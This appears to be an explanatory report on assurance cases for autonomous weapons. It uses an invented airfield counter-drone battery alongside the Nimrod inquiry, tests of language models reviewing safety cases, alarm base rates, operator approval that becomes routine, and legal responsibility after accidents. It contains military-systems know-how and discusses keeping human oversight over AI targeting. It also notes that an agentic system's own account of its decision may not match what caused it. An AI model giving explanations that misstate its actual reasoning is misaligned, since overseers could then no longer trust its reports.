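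He found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Anyone who believes that will see an unassessed hazard as missing paperwork rather than a possible fire, and the work did become largely a box-ticking exercise. The 30 years were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because the permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989 and the first 20 years of flying therefore revealed little about the danger it added.

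People also neglected the parts of the record that might have worried them. UKMAMSOBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, from the full review, says that nobody monitored trends in fuel leaks or analysed the history of duct failures. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The fire hazard from the duct, number H73, was both open and unclassified. An open entry can be acceptable as an honest record of the work that remains. But Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open. The project team later rated H73 "Tolerable" without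 an adequate assessment.

| Organisation | Its task | What Haddon-Cave found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Identify and assess the hazards | It rushed the work, made many errors and presented an incomplete analysis as complete |
| Nimrod project team | Manage and check the work, then settle the remaining risks | It put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully and signed them off |
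| QinetiQ | Give independent advice | It never clarified its role, sent a badly briefed person to the critical meeting and signed without reading any of the reports |

Three organisations had apparently accepted the work, but nobody had checked it properly. Each could probably assume that another had, since the project team had an expert contractor and an independent adviser, and the adviser had a customer who seemed satisfied. QinetiQ's signature should have been the most valuable because the company was independent, but it had no value as evidence because QinetiQ's staff had signed without reading the work.

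The people signing also worked in a ministry under severe pressure. It went through repeated cuts and reorganisations between 1998 and 2006, and its logistics branch had to reduce costs by 20 per cent in five years. The signatories could easily have put off reading long reports about an aircraft everyone believed was safe. Haddon-Cave rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety" and instead blamed structure, culture and procedure.

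He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. Such conclusions deserve some suspicion, because an investigator who knows what caused a fire can easily pick it out of a long list. That concern is weaker here, since H73 was already on the list and somebody only had to finish assessing it.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but bringing them in-house, making them more focused and proportionate, and renaming them "Risk Cases". The new name would remind the people writing them to look for danger. He also recommended wider reforms to who is responsible for an aircraft's safety.

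### Does arguing for safety bias the search?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to the basic form of a safety case. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, read ambiguous results favourably, and stop when the argument looks complete. Training them to write tidier arguments doesn't remove this confirmation bias. Leveson would rather engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they traditionally do in hazard analysis.

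Suppose the battery's visibility sensor stops working on three nights in a month. Two honest engineers could read the same log differently. One, collecting support for the claim of safe shutdown, might record three repairs and note that the battery stopped firing each time, as designed. The other, looking for danger, would check the weather, find that all three nights were foggy, and wonder whether the sensor fails in the conditions it is there to detect.

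Nimrod mostly supports Leveson, because people started from the belief that the aircraft was safe and fitted the case around it. *MASSC Issue 3* describes a related failure, the "apologetic" case, in which authors make the best argument they can from the evidence they already have, and warns of it particularly for systems already in service. Still, people identified H73 despite their bias. The bias seems to have made people less concerned about whether anyone had dealt with H73, and a hazard analysis written by the same people under the same pressure might have gone wrong in the same way.

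Supporters of assurance cases largely accept that the bias exists. For Rushby, the two main problems in evaluating a case are countering this bias and judging the effect of known doubts. One remedy is an independent assessor. *MASSC Issue 3* allows any person or body to do the job, provided that commercial interests, colleagues or senior ranks don't unduly influence them. Those conditions are necessary, but QinetiQ's role shows that an independent assessor is useless without the time and the duty to read. An assessor who receives only the finished case may also adopt its writers' view of which questions matter.

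Another remedy is the Assurance 2.0 rule that authors look for defeaters as they write. SCSC warns that claims written before their evidence exists can become self-fulfilling prophecies, and says the later work should also include a search for counter-evidence. But authors can choose objections they already know how to answer. A reviewer should therefore check who raised each defeater and whether any led to a change in the system. A case with 60 defeaters, all raised by the supplier and dismissed on paper, has probably not been challenged very hard.

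The remedy closest to Leveson's proposal is to have a second team argue for the opposite conclusion. For the Nimrod, that team would have argued that the aircraft would catch fire in flight, and would have had to find a source of fuel, something hot enough to ignite it and a place where the two could meet. That search leads fairly directly to the bay where the fire started. A team arguing that the battery will fire at a helicopter would look for the easiest way to make it do so, and would soon ask what happens when tracks cross.

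An opposing team, which tries to show that the system is dangerous, is expensive because it needs the same access to data as the team that wrote the assurance case. Its objections must also meet a standard of evidence, because an engineer can imagine a disastrous failure for any machine. If the team fails to show that the system is dangerous, how reassuring that is depends on the team's effort and skill. Even so, an opposing team is probably the best use of a limited review budget for a dangerous system, because it gives somebody a reason to finish the awkward analysis that everyone else would rather leave unfinished.

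### Whether cases lead to better decisions

The historical evidence for assurance cases is hard to interpret. The fall in offshore accidents after Piper Alpha may have had other causes. Civil aviation has an excellent safety record but doesn't rely on explicit assurance cases for its software. Its software guidelines, DO-178C, list 71 objectives for the most critical software but don't explain why meeting them is enough. Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious aircraft incident to faulty software, though some incidents had come from faulty requirements. He questions how far that record applies to new kinds of system, and a battery with a trained classifier is one.

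This is weak evidence about decisions, because none of it compares what reviewers decide when they have an assurance case with what they would have decided without one.

Researchers could compare the two formats by giving 60 reviewers the same test data about several batteries, with known faults planted in some of them. Half the reviewers would get the data as ordinary reports and half as written cases. The researchers would then count the faults each group found and the bad batteries it approved. Some batteries would have to deserve approval, or a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score. However, Yu and colleagues explain that there is no public set of correct reviews to compare results against, because of commercial secrecy and security concerns. A defence ministry could run the experiment internally, using old cases whose outcomes it already knows.

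### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could do some of the checking. They used four small published cases, with 24 to 76 elements each, for a lane-keeping system, part of Baidu's self-driving software, a pump that delivers painkillers and an instant-messaging server. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) judged each case on four criteria from the GSN standard: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its structure is correct, whether it is complete and clear enough to understand, and whether it withstands criticism. With three prompt styles and five repeats, this produced 960 reviews.

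The models scored each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average scores were similar, mostly around 3, but they tended to disagree on individual ratings. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. That is very low, though kappa can understate how often raters match when most scores are alike. If each model independently gave a 3 in 80 per cent of cases and a 2 otherwise, any two would match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), yet kappa would be about 0. Either way, the scores did little to distinguish strong cases from weak ones. Kappa also measured only the models' agreement with each other, not with human experts.

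One of the paper's co-authors rated the quality of all 960 reviews, using guidelines agreed with a senior colleague. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.95 when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and a worked example, and 2.92 when it included neither. Even with the better prompt, DeepSeek-R1 was weak on usefulness, scoring about 3 on three of the four usefulness criteria. The ratings depend on the judgement of one person, who helped design the method.

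Some of the models' comments would have helped a reviewer. DeepSeek-R1 pointed out that one set of test logs supported two separate claims in the Baidu case and might not cover both. But all four models sometimes referred to elements that weren't in the case, and they criticised documents they hadn't been given. All of them also missed some duplicate labels. In the pump's case, two goals shared the label G3, one about delivering too much of the drug and one about too little. Gemini reported that neither had any support, although one did.

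All four models also missed some undeveloped goals, which have no argument or evidence beneath them. This is the most worrying error for a military reviewer, because an undeveloped goal is much like a hazard that BAE Systems left "Open". An ordinary program can list every unsupported goal and every repeated label without a language model, and it will produce the same list each time.

The models all date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may well do better. But without cases whose faults are known, it will be hard to tell whether a better-written review is also more accurate. For now, a model is most useful for suggesting defeaters that a person then checks against the evidence. Yu and colleagues warn that reviewers may rely on the models too much, and a fluent automated review could easily become another approval given without reading the reports.

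## What a commander is told before and during a mission

A careful review helps an airfield only if the commander gets its findings in a form she can use. The battery's assurance case might run to 500 pages, and she may have half an hour to read it before dusk. She needs to know when she may switch the battery on, which limits to set, what tends to go wrong, how to tell when conditions are outside the operating envelope, and how much risk remains.

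### One page for the airfield

Suppose the reviewer has agreed, based on new trials of version 3.2, to allow automatic fire where the airspace is closed to civil traffic. The statement below and all its figures are invented.

| Heading | Invented statement: airfield counter-drone battery, software version 3.2, valid for 90 days |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Automatic fire at night, in closed airspace and visibility of at least two kilometres, at up to six drones no wider than two metres and no faster than 150 kilometres per hour. An operator must approve any other shot. |
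| Limits you set | The hours, and an area of up to three kilometres around the runway. Ground friendly drones first, and keep people under cover where debris may fall. |
| Known failures | The software labels 98 per cent of tracks correctly on clear nights and 81 per cent in fog. It may mistake an aircraft without a working transponder for a drone, and may merge tracks that cross. The laser guard may miss a light aircraft flying head-on in drizzle. |
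| Stop automatic fire if | Visibility falls below two kilometres or drizzle starts. A crewed aircraft enters the area. The crew sees a larger or faster drone, or more than six at once. The battery's reported position is wrong. Nobody has checked the laser for 14 days. |
| Expected results | Automatic fire stops about 80 attacks in 100, and fire with operator approval about 60. The chance of a shot at a crewed aircraft is at most 1 in 10,000 per night, or about 1 in 110 over 90 nights. |
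| Not known | How the software labels gliders, and how often both safeguards fail together in drizzle. |
| Questions | The programme's chief engineer, by telephone at any hour. |

The warning signs are things a crew can see or check from the airfield. The page uses "drizzle starts" instead of the more exact "inputs outside the training data" because nobody in the control tower could act on the latter. It also lists the benefit and the danger of using the battery side by side, because the commander has to compare them. According to ExecutiveGov, the September 2026 counter-drone memorandum tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system.

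A page this short makes every line look equally reliable, although a mathematical proof supports the line about the boundary and only eleven test flights support the one about head-on approaches in drizzle. The page also leaves out most of the reasons behind its lines. If light snow starts while visibility is still three kilometres, the commander might carry on because the page doesn't mention snow. A commander who had read in the full case why drizzle can defeat the laser guard would worry about snow too. Giving the reasons for the most important lines is probably worth the space.

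The page also omits assumptions that several pieces of evidence share. If the commander hears that the enemy is faking satellite signals nearby, she will find an instruction on the page to check the battery's position, but nothing to show that the evidence on boundary keeping and the evidence on security both assume genuine signals. If each line cited the matching part of the case, the chief engineer could find this quickly when the commander calls.

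### Formats that others have proposed

A command deciding what to put on such a page could start from the checklist that Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) offer in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the US Navy by the research centre CNA. They collected 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents by both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, and reduced them to 565 questions under 13 headings.

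One question is whether the system can report malfunctions to its operator. If an enemy could jam the link, the answer may be no, and the commander must then reduce the risk, accept it or leave the system switched off. The commander's lawyer would pick the relevant questions with help from technical and operational staff, first during long-range planning and again just before the operation. One heading covers missions so long or so wide-ranging that the planning assumptions may fail before the end.

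Stumborg and colleagues don't rank the questions, because their importance depends on the operation. For example, only two of the documents mentioned recognising an act of surrender, but this could matter enormously in some battles. Asking all 565 questions at a minute each would take more than nine hours, so the checklist's usefulness depends on which questions are chosen. Many of the questions also call for a yes or no when an accurate answer would need qualification. Software might usually recognise helicopters, for instance, but do so less often in fog.

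In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose summarizing the evidence as scores, one for each of the Pentagon's five principles of responsible AI. They work at Georgia Tech, Penn State and Lockheed Martin, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Each score, called an Autonomous Readiness Level, combines a number with an optional letter. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers stand for percentage improvements on that minimum. Letters mark abilities beyond what the law requires, such as A for deliberately reducing harm to civilians.

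The score depends on how ethically difficult the mission is, how capable the system's design and testing show it to be, and how it behaves in many simulated variants of the mission. In one example, an armed drone finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a stationary taxi. Scoring the mission together with the weapon makes sense, because the same battery is riskier beside a gliding club than in a desert. But a commander couldn't tell from a score of "3A" what might change it to a 1 during the night. It is also unclear what a percentage improvement on legality would measure.

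*Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems* (Lange, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach in which staff at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific would review the assurance case before each operation. The approach combines AMLAS, the York method for building assurance arguments for trained components, with a rating of how rigorously the developers worked. Staff would first ask whether the environment is within the range of situations in the training data. If it isn't, they would ask how it differs, whether another argument covers the difference, and whether more data could settle the matter.

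For the airfield's battery, the answers might be that the training data contain no gliders, that the laser guard should block a shot at anything as wide as a glider, and that flying gliders past a disarmed battery for a day would test whether it does. These questions fit a commander's decision best because they are about the specific place and night of the mission. But they require someone at the airfield who can understand the assurance case, and many units won't have anyone who can.

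All three formats are still proposals, and no published account describes a commander using any of them on an operation. Stumborg and colleagues expected the first users of their checklist to be the Navy's developmental squadrons, which work out how to use new uncrewed vehicles.

### Why a good record does not justify one alarm

Suppose 20,000 tracks pass the airfield during a deployment, and 100 of them are hostile drones. The software flags 95 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 199 of the other 19,900, or 1 per cent. Only about 32 per cent of the operator's 294 alarms are therefore real, even though the software has classified 99 per cent of all tracks correctly.

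The test record gives the chance that the software will flag a hostile drone, but the operator needs to know the chance that a flagged track is hostile. That depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of all tracks that are hostile. If the software flagged only 0.1 per cent of the harmless tracks, there would be about 20 false alarms, and about 83 per cent of alarms would be real.

| Hostile drones among 20,000 tracks | Real alarms if the software flags 1 per cent of harmless tracks | Real alarms if it flags 0.1 per cent |
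|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 per cent | 32 per cent |
| 100 | 32 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 1,000 | 83 per cent | 98 per cent |

The commander can't determine from the battery's trials which column applies, because even 300 harmless tracks without a false alarm would rule out only false-alarm rates above about 1 per cent. She can choose the row better than the testers can, because she sees the intelligence reports. A warning of an imminent attack makes every alarm more credible, even though the battery hasn't changed.

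A 32 per cent chance that an alarm is real may still justify a shot. If all the false alarms are gulls, firing at every alarm wastes missiles but protects the aircraft, whereas if a few are helicopters, it could kill people. The commander therefore needs to know what causes the false alarms as well as how common they are.

### What the screen can add

An operator can improve on these odds if her screen shows useful information about the track. One candidate is a confidence score, the probability that the software assigns to its label. The scores are calibrated if, for example, labels shown at 90 per cent are right 90 per cent of the time.

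Confidence scores calibrated at the test range may be inaccurate at the airfield. If half the tracks at the range were hostile, 99 per cent of alarms there would be correct (0.95 ÷ 0.96). At the airfield, 32 per cent of the same software's alarms are correct, but the screen may still show scores near 99 unless engineers adjust them for the lower base rate of hostile tracks.

Correct scores may not change decisions either. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed people forecasts of rain and of loan repayments and asked what they would do. Calibration alone did not bring people's decisions into line with the forecasts. Decisions matched the forecasts significantly better when the researchers also distorted the scores to offset people's known tendency to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones. By their formula, people perceive a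 stated 90 per cent as about 79 per cent, and 5 per cent as about 11 per cent.

Participants' stated trust in the forecasts didn't differ between the versions. The study also measured how closely people followed the forecasts, which isn't quite the same as deciding well. Deliberately distorting the probability a weapon displays seems a poor idea, because an operator might pass the figure to a commander who takes it literally.

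People can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence scores if they quickly find out whether its answers were right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI's answers were right using only its stated confidence, and were told the true result after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55 per cent in the first ten trials to 87 per cent in the last ten. With reversed scores, where high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose from 42 to 69 per cent, but 44 per cent of participants failed to learn the pattern.

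A battery's crew rarely gets such feedback. An operator who rejects an alarm may never learn whether the object was a drone or a gull, because it flies away. Crews could practise on recorded tracks with known answers, but they would have to repeat this after each software update, since a new version may score the same track differently. An experienced operator with habits from the old version could do worse than a beginner.

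In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were also slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain. *AI, Take the Wheel*, however, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and that the effect of its confidence changed substantially with the quality of its explanations.

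The system can also warn the commander when conditions leave the operating envelope. This is simple for measurable limits, because a sensor can report that visibility has dropped below two kilometres. For unfamiliar objects, the software has to estimate how far a track differs from its training data, and it can miss a difference that it doesn't measure. It would not warn the commander, for example, that a gliding club had opened nearby.

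Direct experiments on such warnings in military settings are hard to find. The closest support is a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited in *AI, Take the Wheel*. In that study, showing people where and why an AI might fail improved their reliance on it more than generic accounts of its reasoning did. Warnings also have to come early. Advance warning that fog is expected at 02:00 is much more useful than an alarm at 02:00, when drones are already inside the fence. Richard and colleagues cite research on remote supervision in which the time available to intervene often predicted a successful takeover better than the operator's experience did.

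Source data let the operator check the software's label for herself. Suppose she looks at the camera image after each of the 294 alarms, recognises 90 per cent of the real drones and mistakes 5 per cent of the other objects for drones. She will confirm about 86 real alarms and 10 false ones, so 90 per cent of confirmed alarms will be real. A confidence score is unlikely to give as large a gain. But the calculation assumes that her errors are unrelated to the software's. If the software mistook a gull for a drone using the same blurred camera image, the chance that she makes the same mistake will be higher than 5 per cent.

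Written explanations have the weakest record. In the experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0 per cent of questions correctly alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after then reading its explanation, although their confidence had risen. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance on an AI without a meaningful gain in average accuracy. Persuasive explanations also made response times longer and more variable, which is a serious problem for an operator who has only six seconds.

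*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations brought a small improvement, which came from people following more of the correct advice (74.6 per cent, up from 69.9 per cent without explanations). People overrode 37.7 per cent of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0 per cent without them, a difference that could easily be chance. So the explanations made people agree more often but didn't help them recognise bad advice.

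Whether more agreement is good depends on the share of alarms that are real. If those figures applied to the battery and 83 of every 100 alarms were real, explanations would lead operators to accept about four more real alarms and perhaps 0.4 more false ones. If only 32 were real, they would accept about 1.5 more of each. In that case, an on-screen sentence explaining why a track looks hostile would take seconds to read without improving operators' decisions overall.

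### When approval stops being a check

An operator's approval adds little if she has had no time to form her own view. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, a military planning system continuously reassigns tasks as the condition of units changes. Each officer must handle proposals as fast as the system produces them, so she has the least time for each when the fighting is most intense. If 60 proposals arrive in an hour and a proper review takes three minutes, she can review 20 and must either leave the other 40 waiting or approve them unread.

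According to the study, approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine, so a rate of 99 per cent could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking. When officers approve almost everything, the system is in effect making the decisions. Richard and colleagues want forces to record how often operators reject recommendations, and why.

For the battery, that measurement can be compared with the base rate. If investigators later find that 95 of the 294 alarms were real, a careful crew should have rejected about 199. A log with 290 approvals means that the crew approved at least 195 shots at false alarms, however closely the operators say they looked. The force can test for this problem before any investigation by mixing known false alarms into drills and counting how many the crew rejects.

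Commanders already use AI to work much faster. The Maven Smart System is American software that helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in one Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. This speed could leave officers more time for judgement if the number of targets stayed the same, but the software has also helped American forces attack thousands of Iranian targets in a short period.

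A bad result can come from how certain a commander required the system to be, rather than from hurried approval. Kahn and colleagues think that the use of Lavender, a system that proposed targets to Israeli officers in Gaza, more likely reflected the confidence levels that commanders had agreed to accept. They think early reports that officers had only seconds to judge each target were probably wrong. If they are right, the most important human decision was the choice of a threshold, which somebody made in advance with time to think. A battery's commander makes a similar choice if she can set how certain the software must be before it raises an alarm. A setting that flags 1 per cent of harmless tracks instead of 0.1 per cent produces ten times as many false alarms, however carefully the operator works afterwards.

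The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor, which would give people a smaller role during an engagement. The Joint Staff revised the doctrine without announcing the change, and Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished text. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV, the doctrine also states that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

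The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. An appendix says that automation does not replace human thinking and that commanders are responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tools they use. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions that use AI, but doesn't supply them.

It also expects AI to improve checking by quickly comparing data about a target from several sources. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare proposed targets with public maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. The idea is appealing after the strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon is investigating that strike. Such a check would help most if the map data didn't come from the same intelligence as the proposed target.

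A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision". This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing present systems and the doctrine's new chapter is about future ones. The statement is also about authority, and a commander can have full authority over a decision she had no time to examine. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

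The Pentagon could support its statement with figures on how long officers have for each decision, what they see and how often they refuse. Neither the official's statement nor the doctrine, as Bloomberg reports them, includes any. Until such figures exist, the decisions people make before the shooting starts are better evidence of human control. The airfield's commander can choose the area, hours and alarm threshold during the day, while consulting the chief engineer by telephone. She can also let the system fire automatically at small drones in clear weather, and reserve the operator's attention for the few alarms each week that come in drizzle or near a crewed aircraft.

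## How the basis of assurance affects who answers for an outcome

A battery may shoot down a friendly aircraft even under a careful commander. People will then ask who is responsible, and they may mean different things. Legal liability means a court can award damages against someone or impose a criminal penalty. Command responsibility, a doctrine of international criminal law, can make commanders guilty of crimes their subordinates committed. Professional accountability means a service or an employer can discipline people or end their careers. The duty to explain means giving the families, an ally or the legislature a true account, whether or not anyone did wrong.

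The same accident can lead to different results in a court-martial and in administrative action. In April 1994, two American fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. A court-martial tried one officer, Captain Jim Wang, who had supervised controllers aboard a radar aircraft, and acquitted him. The Air Force's chief of staff still barred Wang and several others from flying duties for at least three years.

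The families of service members who are killed may have nobody to sue. Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), American courts have generally refused claims against the government for deaths that arise from military service. Suppliers may also be protected. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers it knew about but the government did not.

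The basis of assurance matters a good deal for that last condition. If the assurance case states that the battery's software may mistake an aircraft without a transponder for a drone, the supplier can prove it gave the warning, and the officials who read the case can't deny having received it. If the supplier knew of the weakness and said only that the battery was "extensively tested", it may lose the defence. It is less clear how a court would apply the first condition to a trained classifier, since "recognise hostile drones" is not a very precise specification.

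British courts have been more open to such claims. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the Supreme Court let claims proceed over a 2003 incident in which one British tank fired on another. The claimants blamed earlier failures to provide recognition equipment and training. An assurance case records decisions of this kind.

An inquiry can explain an event without judging anyone's conduct. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. According to an official in the Associated Press' *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*, the Army's investigation aimed to establish facts, and looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach. The investigation recommended no disciplinary action. The nearly 400-page report remains unpublished and is heavily redacted, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends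 handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Several of the soldiers' relatives left their briefings frustrated by what they considered a lack of accountability.

### When a commander "should have known"

Command responsibility covers a commander's failure to act. If soldiers are shooting prisoners while reports of it lie unread on their captain's desk, a court can convict him of their crimes even though he never ordered them. Prosecutors must prove that he had effective control over the soldiers, that he knew or should have known what they were doing, and that he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or see that the soldiers faced punishment.

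The treaties differ on what a commander should have known. Additional Protocol I covers superiors who knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, covers a military commander who "should have known" in the circumstances, so it can more easily apply to one who avoided finding out.

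Neither version fits the battery's accident well, because no subordinate committed a crime. Killing one's own troops by mistake is not a war crime, and the operator made an honest error or had no time to decide. The battery has no intentions, so it can't commit a crime either, and a commander can't punish it. The doctrine would apply in the usual way if an operator deliberately approved shots at civilian aircraft and the commander ignored the reports.

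The commander may separately answer for her own carelessness. American service members commit dereliction of duty if they neglect a duty they knew about or reasonably should have known about. The Department of Defense directive requires commanders to use a weapon consistently with its testing and approval, so a commander who allows automatic fire in fog may have neglected a duty. She can hardly claim ignorance if her one-page statement told her to stop automatic fire when visibility fell below two kilometres. But if her confidence came from a demonstration in clear weather, investigators would have to argue that a reasonable officer would have asked about fog, when perhaps none of her colleagues had.

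### One shootdown, two investigations

In an invented accident, a light military aircraft with a dead transponder returns early at 01:12 and flies straight towards the battery. The classifier labels it a hostile drone, and the laser guard measures only the narrow fuselage. The operator has six seconds to stop the shot but doesn't, and the battery fires automatically, killing both people on board.

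Suppose the force had relied on informal confidence. Investigators would then have to ask people what they believed and why. The commander believed that the battery wouldn't fire at an aircraft because she had watched it destroy four out of four drones, and nobody had pointed out that no aircraft flew that day. The official who bought it had heard praise from another base, which has no friendly traffic at night. The supplier had truthfully called it "extensively tested". The crew trusted it after six quiet months.

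Each of these beliefs was understandable, and most depended on somebody else's. Nobody had claimed that the battery could recognise an aircraft without a transponder, so investigators can't find that anyone made a false claim. The witnesses are also recalling their beliefs after an accident, and some will sincerely remember doubts they never had. The only thing investigators can establish to the second is that the operator didn't stop the shot. This makes her the easiest person to criticise, although she had the least opportunity to prevent the accident.

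Now suppose the force had a written case and had given the commander her one-page statement. Investigators can compare events with what people wrote beforehand:

| Question | A finding that would mean "yes" | Whom it points to | What that person might reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the claim false? | The test logs include a shot at a crewed aircraft that the report left out | The supplier's test manager, then the reviewer who didn't trace the figures | The reviewer received only a summary and had 30 days |
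| Was the evidence stale? | Nobody had checked the laser for 16 days, or the airfield had untested software | The maintenance chief or the programme's chief engineer, who own those checks | The airfield had no working test panel |
| Did the crew exceed the operating envelope? | Drizzle had started 20 minutes earlier | The commander, or the operator if the commander had delegated the decision | Nobody at the console could see the drizzle |
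| Had somebody accepted this risk? | The case estimates how often both safeguards fail in drizzle | The official who signed the acceptance | The estimate was reasonable on the evidence at the time |

Several parties may share responsibility for an accident. Suppose the weather log shows that drizzle began at 00:52. The crew should then have stopped automatic fire, so the accident looks like their fault. But the operator was indoors, and the visibility sensor read three kilometres and gave no alarm. Investigators return to the assurance case to find out why anyone expected a crew to notice drizzle at night. They find the instruction to stop firing and an approval that depends on it, but no evidence that crews can follow it. Responsibility then extends to the engineers who wrote the instruction and the official who relied on it.

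The accident doesn't by itself prove the claimed rate was wrong, since the claim allowed for one shot at a crewed aircraft in 10,000 nights. If the force had used its batteries for a total of 500 nights across all airfields, a battery type that only just met the claim would have had about a 5 per cent chance of firing such a shot. After 10,000 nights the chance would be 63 per cent. An early accident is therefore a good reason to suspect the claim, but a later one may fall within the risk the official accepted.

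All four answers may also be "no", because nobody had imagined the cause. Investigators can then judge whether the search for hazards was competent. If it was, perhaps nobody deserves blame, though the force still owes the families an explanation.

### Putting names to risks

In American programmes, a named official must accept each risk identified under MIL-STD-882E (2012), the Department of Defense's system safety standard. Engineers rate the severity and probability of the harm from each hazard, and a matrix combines the two ratings into a high, serious, medium or low risk. Under the department's acquisition rules, a service's top acquisition official accepts high risks, the executive in charge of a group of programmes accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts medium and low ones. A user representative must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

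The period over which engineers state a probability can change which official may accept the risk. A shot at a crewed aircraft could kill, so its severity is "catastrophic". The standard's sample scale measures probability over the life of the item. If a battery fires one such shot in 10,000 nights on average, the chance of at least one in ten years of nightly use is about 31 per cent, which makes the risk "high". If the programme office quoted the chance for a single night instead, the same battery would be placed three bands lower on the probability scale. Its risk would then be only "serious", and a less senior official could accept it.

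The standard also covers missing evidence. It requires the most rigorous analysis and testing for software that controls dangerous functions on its own, and treats any of that work left undone as a risk for the programme manager to decide on. But nobody can formally accept the risk from a hazard that was never listed. Investigators can still question the official who signed for a risk, although that person may have left the job years before an accident. Only the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for autonomous weapons, so a waiver can also be traced to a named person.

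After the Nimrod inquiry, Britain made named officers, called duty holders, personally responsible for risks to life. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues explain how the Royal Navy uses them in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* More senior duty holders may tolerate greater risks to life. A ship's commanding officer manages minor risks and passes major ones up the chain. In an emergency, the commanding officer may deliberately breach a limit without asking first if the breach is justifiable, but is then accountable for it, however great the risk to life.

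A similar rule would suit the airfield. If drones attack during drizzle, the commander might reasonably leave automatic fire on, because the parked aircraft would otherwise burn. She would be breaking a limit somebody else set and would have to justify that choice afterwards.

The Navy divides safety between equipment authorities, who show that a machine is safe to operate, and training authorities, who show that people can operate it safely. Spayne and colleagues compare this to British roads, where a car needs a test certificate and its driver needs a licence, and argue that autonomy strains the arrangement. In automatic mode, the battery does part of the operator's job but is certified only as equipment. Training authorities know how to examine people but not training data, and equipment authorities can't assess a trained model with their usual software methods.

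Spayne and colleagues propose a third kind of assurance, that a system is "safe to operate itself safely", and expect that some systems will never qualify. The proposal was still being validated through interviews when they wrote. In 20 interviews with defence and industry staff, most participants confused automated systems with autonomous ones. This is worrying because they may have to advise a duty holder on which risks to accept.

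### What a decision record must hold

Names and signatures show who accepted a risk, but investigators also need to know what happened on the night. For the battery, the decision record should hold at least:

- the software version, its settings, the contents of any memory, and the date of the last check on each sensor
- the area, hours and alarm threshold in force, who set them, and which version of the one-page statement the commander had
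- the radar, camera and laser readings as the software received them, so that engineers can rerun the decision
- every label and score, the result of each guard, and the rule under which the battery fired or held its fire
- the operator's screen, second by second, because the software may have calculated a low confidence score without displaying it
- every approval, refusal and override, and the radio messages around them
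- the time of each event on a single clock, and a log of everyone who has opened or copied the record.

A copy of the record should be kept somewhere that neither the unit nor the supplier controls, since both may have an interest in the findings. For an agentic system, the record also needs to include every tool use and every message between agents. Investigators can read the system's own written explanation, but they shouldn't assume that it describes what caused the decision.

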